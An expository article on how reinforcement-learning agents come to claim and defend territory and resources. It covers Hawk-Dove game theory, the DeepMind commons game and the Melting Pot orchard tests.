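# Territory and resource claiming among reinforcement-learning agents

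## What it means for a learning agent to respect a claim

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning train several artificial agents at once in a shared environment, where each agent adjusts its behavior to raise its reward. If space is short, or if the agents harvest a resource that can run out, they have to settle who uses what. They may fight over every patch, drive one another off, drift apart, or divide the map and keep to their own parts. Researchers on territory and resource claiming study which of these happens and why. Since 2017 they have built simulated worlds for this, many of them working at DeepMind. The first was a shared orchard whose apples stop growing back if the agents strip it, and later ones include games in which agents claim territory by painting it.

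Biologists had studied the same problem in animals for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The term "respect" is difficult because an agent that keeps off a neighbor's patch may have learned something like a rule of ownership, or it may only have learned that the neighbor will shoot it. These are hard to tell apart in a recording of one game, but the agent would behave differently in each case when the neighbor is away or a stranger takes its place.

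### Two agents and a patch of apples

An agent in these experiments is a neural network that controls a figure on a grid. At every time step the network receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that the designers attach to events such as eating an apple. The network's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The return is the total reward over an episode, which lasts a thousand steps in many of the games. Training changes the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

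Such a world is formally called a partially observed Markov game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines it for any number of players. The world has a state, meaning where everything is and what condition it is in. Each player receives its own partial view of that state, and all players choose an action at the same moment. The game is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the players' joint action, not on earlier history. Each player then gets an individual reward, and one player's gain need not be another's loss. The agents are not told the rules and have to discover them by acting. A policy, in this definition, assigns probabilities to actions given everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode, so it can use memory.

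In a simple example, two agents, A and B, share a small map with one patch of apples in a corner, and each apple is worth one point. A reaches the patch first and harvests there for a while before B arrives. In the standard setup that Leibo and colleagues use, an agent sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, which extends nine squares ahead, one behind, and five to either side. B may therefore see A among the apples, or only the apples if A has wandered off. B can walk in and eat, fire a beam at A, or turn away.

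Nothing in B's reward refers to who came first. If B turns away, it learned to do so from consequences during training. Perhaps A's beam hit B near this corner in earlier episodes, or perhaps there was usually more to eat elsewhere. B also needs some information about the claim. Unless A's arrival left a visible mark, or B's network retains a memory of having seen A there, B can't tell that the patch is claimed. A is also learning, so B faces an environment that keeps changing, and any restraint B learns is toward the particular agents it trained with.

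### Hawks, Doves and owners

The classic explanation of why anyone would give way to an owner comes from evolutionary game theory. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) starts from a game between two strategies, Hawk and Dove. Two contestants compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk escalates until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if the other escalates. An injured contestant loses C (written D in the paper). When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so the average payoff is (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time, for an average payoff of V/2.

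Let V be 4 and C be 6, so the loser of a fight loses more than the prize is worth. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2 from each other, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1, so Doves spread too. The population settles where both strategies earn the same. If p is the probability of playing Hawk, that happens when −p + 4(1 − p) = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, or V/C in general. Four meetings in nine then end in a fight, and the average payoff is 2/3, compared with 2 if everyone played Dove.

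Now suppose that one contestant arrived first, and both can tell which. Arriving first makes nobody stronger and does not change the value of the resource. Maynard Smith and Parker call this an uncorrelated asymmetry. Contestants can then follow a rule that Maynard Smith named Bourgeois, escalating if they hold the resource and retreating if they do not. Each player holds the resource in half of its contests, so the payoffs that involve Bourgeois are averages of the Hawk and Dove entries. The numbers below use the formulas from a University of Maryland lecture slide, with V = 4 and C = 6.

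| Payoff to | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 4 | 3V/4 − C/4 = 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 | V/4 = 1 |
| Bourgeois | (V − C)/4 = −0.5 | 3V/4 = 3 | V/2 = 2 |

In a population of Bourgeois players (the last column), Bourgeois earns 2, an intruding Hawk earns 1.5 and an intruding Dove earns 1, so neither can invade. Biologists call such a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can beat it once everybody plays it. Bourgeois can also displace the earlier mixture of Hawk and Dove. Against that mixture, a Bourgeois player earns 2/3, the same as everyone else, but against another Bourgeois player it earns 2, where a mixed player would earn 1.33.

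The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In a teaching page for the College of the Holy Cross (2000), Kenneth Prestwich uses a version in which two Doves waste part of the prize on displaying at each other. Against Bourgeois, Bourgeois still earns 25, while Hawk earns 12.5 and Dove earns 7.5. The result does require fighting to be harmful enough. If V is larger than C, Hawk takes over and ownership no longer matters.

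Maynard Smith and Parker saw at once that the arithmetic works just as well for the reverse rule, under which the owner retreats and the newcomer escalates. Players of the reverse rule also earn 2 from one another. A Bourgeois player among them fights whenever it owns the resource and enters a display contest whenever it does not, for an average of 0.5. So the theory explains why some convention should settle contests, but not why it should favor owners. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) repeat Maynard Smith's one example of the reverse rule in nature, a social spider.

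The evidence from animals is mixed. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops and normally drive off strangers with little fighting. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released both on the same day. They fought for a long time and damaged each other, as one would expect if each behaved as the owner. Hans Kummer's experiment with hamadryas baboons has the better design. He put a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes, then let in a second male who had been watching. The second male avoided conflict. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, and again the first arrival kept her. Since the pair of males was the same both times, a difference in strength cannot explain both outcomes.

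Later work has cast doubt on the idea of a pure convention. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, review a well-known field experiment on the speckled wood butterfly in which a newly installed owner always beat the previous one. But in later observations, when an owner left its patch of sunlight for a while and another male moved in, the original owner usually won the patch back. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners do tend to win, but mostly because they are stronger or have more to lose. A simulated agent can have a similar advantage if holding a patch means standing in its only doorway with a clear line of fire.

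All of this concerns natural selection, whereas agents in a simulation learn. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) put very simple reinforcement learners into the Hawk-Dove game. Each learner kept one pair of weights for acting as host and another for acting as visitor, chose Hawk or Dove in proportion to the weights, and added each payoff to the weight of the action it had just taken, while older experience slowly faded. When visitors picked their hosts at random and the payoffs were symmetrical, populations split evenly between Bourgeois and the reverse rule. When the learners could also learn whom to visit, the reverse rule became by far the most common outcome, because visitors kept returning to hosts who gave way. These learners are far cruder than a neural network on a grid, but the result counts against assuming that reward learning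 favors owners by default. If trained agents do favor owners, something in the rules of their environment is probably the cause.

The Hawk-Dove game also leaves out the case that matters most for respect, in which the owner is absent. A Bourgeois intruder retreats from an owner who is present and ready to fight, but the model doesn't specify what the intruder does when the owner is away. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (Berger and De Silva, 2021) comes closer with a two-move game. A passer-by either takes the owner's resource or respects it. If the passer-by takes it, the owner either yields or fights, and a fight hurts both. In a single meeting between strangers, the owner gains nothing by fighting, so the threat is empty, and the stable outcome is that passers-by take and owners yield. Restraint can spread if passers-by can find out, for a small loss of payoff,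 what an owner did the last time someone stole from it. It collapses again if they can learn the owner's full record, because owners then drift toward fighting just often enough that passers-by do equally well by taking or holding back, and checking the record is no longer worth the lost payoff. Passers-by in this model hold back only to avoid a fight and attach no value to the claim itself.

### When guarding pays

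Hawk-Dove assumes that somebody holds the resource. The standard account of when a resource is worth holding predates it. In *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems* (1964), Jerram Brown tried to explain why some birds defend large feeding territories while others defend only a nest, or nothing. Brown proposed economic defendability, the idea that animals should defend a resource only when it is in short supply and the gains from defense outweigh the time, energy, lost opportunities and risk of injury.

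Brown's cases show two reasons why defending food may not be worthwhile. Brandt's cormorants feed at sea, where no bird could keep others off the fish, so they defend only a few feet around the nest, however hard they compete for food. A male sage grouse could guard food for the young, but food is plentiful in the breeding season, and a conspicuous male near the nest would draw predators. Brown calls this food "physically but not economically defendable".

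In the apple patch, defense mostly takes time, because A isn't eating while it patrols and fires. Suppose the patch yields A 10 apples if it keeps B out and 6 if it shares, and guarding uses time in which A could have picked 3. Guarding then leaves A with 7 apples, one more than sharing. If the patch were harder to watch and A lost 5 apples by guarding, it would do better to share. Because the comparison is with what A would get without guarding, even a rich patch may not be worth defending if there are plenty of apples for both. A wall with one narrow gap can make the same patch easier to guard, so the layout of the map deserves as much attention as the learning algorithm.

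### Four behaviors that look alike on a map

A partition appears as separate blocks of color, with little overlap, on a plot of where each agent spent its time. At least four different things can produce a partition.

The most obvious reason for agent B to stay out of agent A's territory is force. A fires at any agent that comes near, and B has learned to keep its distance. B is only avoiding being hit, and it should move in soon after A leaves.

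Agents can also spread out simply to avoid crowding, because two agents on one patch get in each other's way and split the harvest. *Space partitioning in wild, non-territorial mountain gorillas* describes gorilla groups whose home ranges overlap but whose core areas are largely exclusive, and attributes the pattern to mutual avoidance without defended boundaries. Linklater (2011), commenting on research into the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile, makes the general point that exclusive use of a range and loyalty to one site can both arise without territorial behavior. *How do animal territories form and change?* discusses a model in which simulated animals wander at random, leave scent as they go, and never step onto a square that carries another animal's fresh scent. Each animal ends up with a territory, although the model includes no fighting and no resources to steal.

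Walls can also force a partition. If each agent starts in its own room and getting into the next one takes effort, the blocks of color match the layout of the rooms. The agents might take all the resources from each other's rooms if the doors were open.

An agent respects a claim when it leaves a resource alone because another agent has claimed it. Suppose agent B finds ripe apples that agent A has claimed. A is nowhere near, no barrier blocks the way, and eating would bring an immediate reward, but B leaves the apples alone. To test whether the claim explains this, an experimenter must remove the owner and any barriers, keep the resource valuable, and compare B's behavior at the claimed patch with its behavior at an identical unclaimed patch. If B ignores both patches, the test is uninformative, since B may not have learned to eat there. If B eats only the unclaimed apples, it is responding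 to the claim or to something that goes along with it.

To find out whether an agent is deferring to a prior claim or to something else, the experimenter has to change who came first and hold everything else fixed, as Kummer did with the baboons. If A and B each defer when the other arrived first, priority explains the deference. If B gives way both times, the likelier cause is that A is the better shot, or that B has had bad experiences in that corner. The swap also exposes a weaker habit. Morris and MacEachern's *Respect for property rights* includes simulated animals with this habit, called "pre-emptive" individuals, which look only for unoccupied space and surrender it when an aggressive rival challenges them. Such an individual never attacks a holder, but it responds only to occupancy, so it treats an empty patch as free to use, whoever was there an hour ago.

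Deterrence complicates this test. *Punish the thief* (Hinsch and Komdeur, 2017) shows in a model that defense can maintain ownership even when it rarely stops a theft, because it teaches potential thieves to be careful around aggressive owners. An agent might leave an unguarded patch alone because the owner will return and retaliate. That still counts as respect in the sense used here, which requires only that taking the patch would benefit the agent in the short run and that no defender is at hand. But this respect depends on the threat of punishment, and it should fade if the owner loses the means to punish. An experiment in which the owner is out of sight but still able to punish cannot distinguish it from respect that does not depend on that threat.

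### How Melting Pot tests trained agents

Much of the later evidence comes from Melting Pot, a suite of games and tests that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022). The suite is still in use. For example, *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) reports using three of the suite's games, including a version of the shared orchard, to test a method for giving game characters distinct personalities.

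Agents that train together adapt to one another, so a group may score well only because every member has learned the others' habits. The training score (the self-play score) can't be used to detect this. Melting Pot addresses the problem by separating the physical environment from the agents in it. The environment, called the substrate, consists of the map, the objects and the rules. Researchers may train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. In the test, the focal agents share the game with a background population, made up of agents that the suite's designers trained beforehand and that the focal agents have never met. A substrate combined with a background population is called a test scenario, and the focal agents can't learn during it.

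A scenario is in resident mode when focal agents are the majority, and it tests whether their way of living together holds up with a few strangers present. It is in visitor mode when focal agents are the minority. Leibo and colleagues intend visitor mode partly as a check on whether a newcomer can pick up the conventions of the population around it. The two modes raise quite different territorial problems, since residents may have to defend their territory against an unfamiliar raider, while a visitor may arrive on a map that others have already divided.

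The 2021 protocol also includes a universalization test, which has no background population. The experimenters draw one trained policy and give every player a copy of it, to see what happens when everyone behaves the same way. A policy that does well by seizing territory from timid neighbors does badly when all its neighbors are equally aggressive. The ordinary scenarios have some of the same effect, because the experimenters draw each focal player independently. If one agent has learned always to take the north room and another always the south, the draw in Melting Pot 2.0 can produce two copies of the northern agent, which then compete for one room instead of dividing the two. Only agents that settle who goes where during the game avoid this problem.

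The main score is the average return of the focal players, excluding the background players. Because games use different point scales, the designers rescale returns so that the worst agent tested scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random. The best is usually an exploiter, an agent trained directly on the test scenario, whereas the agents under test never train on it. Both bounds are rough. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios where the exploiter did no better than the random agent, including one from the Territory games and one from a walled version of the orchard, and they warn that rescaled scores look artificially high in such cases.

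A bigger limitation for present purposes is that the score measures how much the focal agents earned, not how they earned it. A visitor that harvests the patches of absent strangers raises its score, provided nobody retaliates. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a related problem when they analyzed a public Melting Pot contest with 23 teams. The top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that called for no cooperative ability, some lower-scoring entries appeared to be better cooperators, and the organizers reported that the winner had hard-coded a policy for particular games. Leibo and colleagues do suggest a second measure, the average return of the background players, which would at least reflect the strangers' loss when a visitor takes what they were holding.

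## The commons game: agents that guard a patch of apples

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues built the shared orchard for *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), four years before Melting Pot. They wanted to study resources such as fisheries, groundwater and pastures, where it is hard to keep anyone out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. Standard game theory predicts that self-interested users will run such a resource down, because each keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the damage. Real communities often avoid this. Some fishing communities divide the water into territories, and people in the laboratory game that inspired the 2017 study often divided their resource too. Perolat and colleagues wanted to see what would happen if users could not talk or bargain and could learn only by trial and error.

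### A patch that can die

In the commons game, agents earn one point for each apple they eat. The probability that an empty apple square grows a new apple at each time step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples hanging nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
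| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

The number of apples an agent leaves in a patch strongly affects how many it can eat later. In a patch of five apple squares arranged in a cross, each square lies within two squares of all the others. An agent that eats all five apples gets five points, and nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. If the agent eats two and leaves three, each of the two empty squares has a 5 percent chance of regrowing an apple at every step. Together they produce about one apple every ten steps, or roughly 100 in an episode, provided the agent eats only what grows back. If it leaves only two apples, the yield drops to about 30.

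The agents also discount the future, so an apple counts for 1 percent less with every step of delay. An agent alone with this patch should still hold back, because the stream of new apples is worth about ten apples to it now, compared with three for the apples still hanging. But if a second agent is going to strip the patch within 20 steps, the regrowth until then is worth less than two apples, and the first agent does better to eat the last three at once. Leaving them is better in this example only if the agent can expect to keep the patch for about 35 steps. Being able to hold others off therefore gives an agent a reason to conserve apples.

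Perolat and colleagues confirmed the part of this argument about a single agent. They put one agent on a small map where a player moving at random sometimes eats every apple. The agent learned a nearly optimal route that kept the apples growing.

### Twelve learners and four measures

The main experiments used twelve agents. Each could step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a "time-out beam". The beam was five squares wide and reached up to 20 squares ahead, although the main training run used a length of 10. Any agent in its path left the game for 25 steps. A hit didn't directly change anyone's score, but the victim couldn't eat while it was out of the game, and the shooter had to spend time chasing and aiming.

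Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a standard method at the time, and did not model the others' learning. The network estimates the total discounted reward that will follow each available action. After each step, training moves the estimate for the chosen action toward the reward just received plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next situation. To explore, the agent acted at random all of the time at the start of training and a tenth of the time later on. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest estimate.

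One agent's return is a poor measure of how well the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that later studies of the game still use. Below, N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode, and Rᵢ is the return of agent i. The researchers averaged over episodes.

- Efficiency is U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T, the number of apples that the whole group eats per step.
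- Equality is E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), or one minus the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents eat the same amount. With twelve agents it falls to 1/12 if one of them eats everything.
- Sustainability is S = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i eats an apple. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500. A group that eats steadily and runs out halfway scores about 250.
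- Peace is P = (N × T − time-out steps) / T, where the time-out steps are summed over all agents. This is the average number of agents in play. It is 12 if nobody fires, and each hit lowers it by 0.025.

### How fighting brought the apples back

The main run took place on a large map without inner walls. One agent could not eat all the apples on it, but several easily could. Training went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

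The initial naivety phase lasted about 900 episodes. The agents began by moving at random and ate only the apples they bumped into, so the orchard stayed full. Gradually they learned to head for the places with the most apples. They found no use for the beam and stopped firing it, so peace rose. The group's efficiency in this phase was close to its peak, even though the agents were barely competent.

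Once the agents had learned to harvest well, each one picked apples as fast as it could, and the apples had no time to grow back. At the worst point, the map was bare by about step 500, and the agents ate less than half as many apples per episode as they had when they moved at random. No agent could have fixed this by holding back alone, since the others would have eaten the apples it left.

The recovery began around episode 1,500, when some agents learned to tag a rival when few apples were left and eat the apples it would have taken. They then began tagging when apples were more and more plentiful. From then on, peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

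Perolat and colleagues attribute this to tagging, which reduces the number of agents harvesting. Suppose the agents land 160 hits in an episode. Those hits remove 4,000 of the 12,000 agent steps, so on average only eight agents are eating at any time. More apples stay on the trees, and the empty squares among them refill faster. Each agent fires to get more apples for itself, and preserving the orchard is a side effect.

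A control run with the beam disabled supports this. The agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and the final sustainability score was considerably lower. The control shows that the beam made the difference, but not how. Tagging might reduce harvesting across the whole map by taking agents out of play, or it might let some agents protect particular places. A further control that removed agents at random, as often as tagging did, would have shown whether removing agents is enough by itself.

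It is also unclear how reliably the three phases occur. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, the conference that accepted the paper, asked in a publicly posted review how many runs were averaged to produce the training curves, and requested the source code. The published paper doesn't give the number. An independent programmer later released *commons game*, a re-implementation with a somewhat different learning algorithm and network, but its page includes no training results.

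### Later orchards that did not recover

More recent experiments suggest that the recovery depends on the settings. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent Q-learners in an open-source version of the game, usually known as Harvest. The average return peaked near 67 apples per agent early in training, then declined to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260. Wu reports no recovery, although the agents had a beam and trained well past 5,000 episodes. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found much the same with ten Q-learners and a 25-step beam. As training went on, their agents zapped each other more but still depleted the orchard.

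Both experiments differ from the original in several ways, including the number of agents. Wu's agents also saw only five squares in each direction, while the 2017 agents saw about 20 squares ahead and ten to either side. Agents with a short view may not hit their rivals often enough to prevent overharvesting, but this is a guess, because none of these studies varied the view. The 2017 result shows that conflict can preserve the apple supply, but the later results give good reason not to expect this as a rule.

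Wu also preserved the apples by giving each agent an extra reward or penalty according to its reputation. An agent's reputation fell when others saw it eat one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. It rose when they saw the agent stand next to one of those last apples without eating it. Returns rose above 110 apples per agent, and agents spent less time out of play. Q-learners can evidently learn restraint in this kind of orchard if it is rewarded, and here the designers had added that reward. In the original game, an agent gains from sparing an apple only if it is still around to eat what grows back.

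Language models run into the same difficulty. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language-model agents play a harvest game in which eaten apples grow back faster when others hang nearby. They tested eight models, and no team kept the apples growing for a full 400-step trial. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lasted longest because they waited for apples to regrow. When one Claude agent played with four other models, it learned that its rivals stripped every patch anyway, and it stopped waiting. Its beam reached only two squares and sent a rival back to a starting point for 12 steps. One Claude agent noted that zapping its worst rival "once or twice did not stop it". An agent with so weak a weapon can't keep a patch long enough to benefit from restraint, which fits the arithmetic of the five-apple cross. But Guo and colleagues did not vary the beam or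 measure territory, so their experiment doesn't establish that the weak beam was why the agent stopped waiting.

### One armed agent among twelve

In the main 2017 run, every agent had the same weapon, and the recovery did not depend on territories. Perolat and colleagues saw guarding more clearly when they armed only one of the twelve agents. They trained several such groups from different random starting points and compared how widely each agent moved (the variance of its position) with how much it ate.

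The armed agent moved over a smaller part of the map than the eleven unarmed agents and ate more. It took over an area, used the beam to keep the others out, and usually kept the apples inside growing. In one typical episode, it held the lower left corner. The unarmed agents had most of the map and generally stripped it of apples.

Local defense is a more likely explanation here than thinning the population. To keep all eleven rivals out of play for a whole episode, the armed agent would have to hit each one every 25 steps, or 440 hits in total. Unless it often hit several at once, it would spend nearly half its time firing. It could defend its own patch with far fewer hits by firing only at agents that came near. The apples also survived inside its area and not elsewhere, which suggests local defense.

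The experiment shows that a reward-seeking agent can learn to claim territory without being told to. It also supports an old argument from economics, that an owner who can exclude others will look after a resource because the future harvest is its own. It is not evidence of a convention about ownership, because only the armed agent could fight, and its strength alone could account for what it held. A test equivalent to Kummer's swap with the baboons would let unarmed agents settle on a patch before the armed one arrives. If the armed agent drove them off, its weapon would explain ownership.

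The advantage may also have to be exclusive. Demir and colleagues gave five of their ten agents a wider beam. Those five zapped more effectively, but the group still ended up in conflict, with little restraint on either side, and failed to preserve the orchard. The researchers did not track where agents spent their time, so some of the five could have held small areas for a while.

### Doors, and the first agent to learn

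Perolat and colleagues next asked whether agents of equal ability would exclude one another if the map made it easy. They gave all twelve agents the beam again and trained them on four maps. Walls divided three of the maps into regions. The researchers varied the number of entrances, and on one map they also packed the apples closer together in the top left region, so they grew back faster there. For each map, they picked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes and tracked its return after that.

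| Map | Entrances to each region | Apples | Equality among agents | Lead of the early winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single entrance | 1 | same in all regions | lower | temporary |
| Unequal regions | 1 | denser in the top left | lower | lasting |
| Several entrances | 3 | same in all regions | higher | none |
| No inner walls | open | same places as on the first map | higher | none |

Single entrances made rewards more unequal. On maps where regions had only one entrance, the first agent that learned to keep others out of a region took most of the rewards for a long time. Learning early brought no such advantage where regions had three entrances or no walls. Three of the maps had the same number of apples in the same places, so differences in the food supply can't explain this. The result fits Brown's idea of economic defendability, since one entrance takes far less time to watch than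 three.

The early winner's lead faded on the map with equal regions. A likely reason is that other agents learned the same tactic and had three equally good regions to use it on. On the map with one rich region, the others never caught up. An agent that already holds the best region has more practice at defending it, and its rivals have no equally good region to move to. Perolat and colleagues did not test this explanation.

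This experiment has two limits as evidence of ownership. It reports only returns, so the reader has to infer from their inequality that particular agents held particular regions. Also, the winner was the first agent to learn, over hundreds of episodes, rather than the first to arrive in a given episode. A lasting lead therefore shows lasting skill or possession of a good position, but not that the losers deferred to an agent because it had arrived earlier. Melting Pot later turned the walled map into standard test games, with rooms that require one or two defenders.

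### Why everyone ends up armed

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to examine whether tagging would persist even though a group does badly when all its members fight. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced this kind of diagram for situations where people choose between two options and the payoff depends on how many others choose each. Here, the options are a policy that tags and one that doesn't.

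For any one agent, the diagram's horizontal axis shows how many of the other eleven do not tag. One curve shows the average return the agent can expect if it tags, and another shows its return if it doesn't. If the curve for tagging is higher at every point, tagging is the better choice whatever the others do, and game theorists call it dominant. A third curve shows the average return of the whole group for each mix of taggers and non-taggers, so its highest point marks the best mix for the group. The game is too complicated for anyone to calculate the curves, so the researchers estimated them by simulation.

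After 3,000 episodes, tagging was the dominant strategy, so the stable outcome, in which no agent can gain by switching alone, is for all twelve to tag. The group as a whole did best when five agents tagged and seven did not, though one NIPS reviewer thought the same curve peaked at six of each. Either way, the best mix has far fewer taggers than self-interest leads to.

The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, whenever one agent switched from tagging to not tagging, everyone else's return fell. After 3,000 episodes, this was true only until more than five agents had given up tagging, after which each further switch helped the remaining taggers and hurt the non-taggers. The taggers probably gained because they had one fewer rival that tagged, while the non-taggers had one more competitor for unguarded apples.

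A hit in the commons game injures no one, so the game is close to a Hawk-Dove game in which fights do little harm. Hawks take over in that version, so a Bourgeois strategy is unlikely to spread under the commons game's rules.

A policy that doesn't tag isn't necessarily restrained, though. The 2017 agents that couldn't tag were peaceful, but they still stripped the map of apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) draws the diagram for restraint instead of tagging. It alters Harvest so that some agents cannot pick apples where few are left, and compares them with agents that can. Harvest is a social dilemma by this definition too. The diagram has since become a common check on new games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a set of fast re-implementations that includes the walled orchards.

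*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives rewards for a two-agent version, and counts an agent as defecting if it stuns its rival and harvests without restraint. If both agents hold back, each gets a reward of about 0.3 per step. If both defect, each gets 0.06. If only one defects, it gets 0.9 and the other gets −0.01, because the game subtracts a small penalty at every step. Each agent is better off defecting whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

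Surprisingly, the agents in this version earn more in total when one shuts the other out (0.89) than when both show restraint (0.6), although the excluding agent gets all of it. If the two could take turns at being excluded, both would do better than by sharing. The standard definition of a social dilemma, which Demir and colleagues also use, rules out games where this is true, so these payoffs do not quite fit it. They are consistent with the 2017 result, in which the armed agent's patch flourished because it ate there alone.

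### If the guard left

The armed agent kept others off its patch by force. Perolat and colleagues did not test whether the others would have stayed away without force, for example by removing the agent from its patch after training, or by disabling its beam and waiting for the others to notice. They also did not report how often the agent had to fire, which would at least have shown whether intruders became rare.

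These agents are unlikely to respect an absent owner's claim. Each network chooses an action from the current view and keeps no memory of earlier steps. Apples carry no mark to show who has been tending them. Each agent also appears blue in its own view and red in everyone else's, so the unarmed agents could not identify the armed one by its color. Another NIPS reviewer wondered what agents would do if they could recognize which of their neighbors zap. As it was, they could learn to avoid a place, or any red figure among the apples, but they had no information from which to learn that a particular agent had been there first.

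The other agents could still form a habit that resembles respect. If the armed agent held the same corner in every episode, the others might associate that corner with lost time and keep away for a while after the guard had gone. An experimenter could check by moving the guard to a different corner. If the others kept avoiding the old corner and walked into the new one, they would be responding to the location. If they entered any patch as soon as no other agent was in sight, they would only have been avoiding the beam. I expect they would enter, because heading for dense apples was one of the first things the agents of 2017 learned, and a guarded patch has the densest apples on the map.

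Agents can also divide a map without force. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write a single program to run all ten agents in Gathering, a related game whose apples return every 25 steps however many the agents have eaten. The language models revised their programs over several rounds, and some of these gave each agent the part of the map that it could reach soonest and never fired the beam. The best set of programs collected 4.59 apples per step for the group and reached an equality of 0.97, while a simple program that sends every agent to its nearest apple collected 1.29 apples per step. The division depended on the agents' shared code, which gave them all the same rule for dividing the map. Every agent could also see the whole map, and Gallego did not add a player that followed a different rule.

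## Orchards with walls: one or two defenders per room

Commons Harvest, the shared orchard in Melting Pot, has three versions called Open, Closed and Partnership. They differ mainly in their walls. Open has no interior walls. In Closed, apples grow in rooms with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room. Rooms in Partnership have two entrances, so guarding one takes two agents.

In the 2021 release, Leibo and colleagues put sixteen players on each map. Apples grow back more slowly than in the 2017 commons game. At each step, an empty square has a 2.5 percent chance of regrowing its apple if at least three apples are nearby, 0.5 percent if two are, and 0.1 percent if only one is. With one apple nearby, regrowth therefore takes about 1,000 steps, the length of an episode.

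Slower growth makes it more important for an agent to keep its patch. In the cross of five apple squares, an agent that always leaves three apples uneaten gets about 50 new ones in an episode. If no rival can reach the patch, that future harvest is worth about five apples to the agent now, compared with three for eating the remaining apples immediately. If a rival might strip the patch, leaving the three apples is better only when the agent can expect to keep the patch for about 90 steps, up from 35 in the 2017 game.

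A room with one door makes that expectation realistic. According to Leibo and colleagues, the walls turn one hard multi-agent problem into several independent single-agent problems. An agent enters a room and learns to zap anyone who comes down the corridor. Once it can do this reliably, it is in the same position as the lone agent of 2017 and has no reason to eat the last apple in a patch until the episode is nearly over. Agapiou and colleagues add that agents learn restraint more easily if they have first learned to keep others out.

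### Selfish agents did best behind walls

Leibo and colleagues trained groups with three learning algorithms: A3C, an established general method; V-MPO, a newer one that did very well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. All three used networks with memory, which the 2017 agents lacked. The researchers also trained a prosocial version of each, rewarded with the group's average return. The table shows the average number of apples per agent when agents played with their training partners.

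| Map | V-MPO selfish | V-MPO prosocial | A3C selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 16.3 | 65.7 | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 30.0 |
| Closed | 99.4 | 26.1 | 50.6 | 16.8 | 52.9 | 27.6 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 21.1 | 45.3 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 19.0 | 39.5 | 0.2 |

In Open, the selfish agents learned behavior that led to a tragedy of the commons, and they collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. In Closed, selfish V-MPO agents earned six times as much as in Open. With all three algorithms, selfish agents did better in Closed than in Open, and prosocial agents did worse.

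The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per map. V-MPO's large lead in Closed may also be due mostly to PopArt, a component that rescales the network's estimates of future reward, which only V-MPO had among the three algorithms in 2021. When Agapiou and colleagues added PopArt to the other two, the successor to A3C overtook V-MPO on average across the suite, and they suspect PopArt was the reason.

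The averages also don't show how unevenly the agents shared the apples. An agent that holds a room leaves fewer apples for those outside. Agapiou and colleagues note that agents could in principle take turns in the rooms, harvesting just as much and sharing it more equally. They had never seen agents learn to do this, and the main Melting Pot score, which counts only the average, would not reward it.

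### Why shared reward worked only in the open

The success of shared reward in Open, where nobody can guard the apples, follows fairly directly from the reward itself. Each apple gives all sixteen agents a sixteenth of a point, whoever eats it. An agent gains nothing by taking the last apple before a neighbor does, and every agent loses its share of the future harvest if the patch dies, so each has a reason to hold back.

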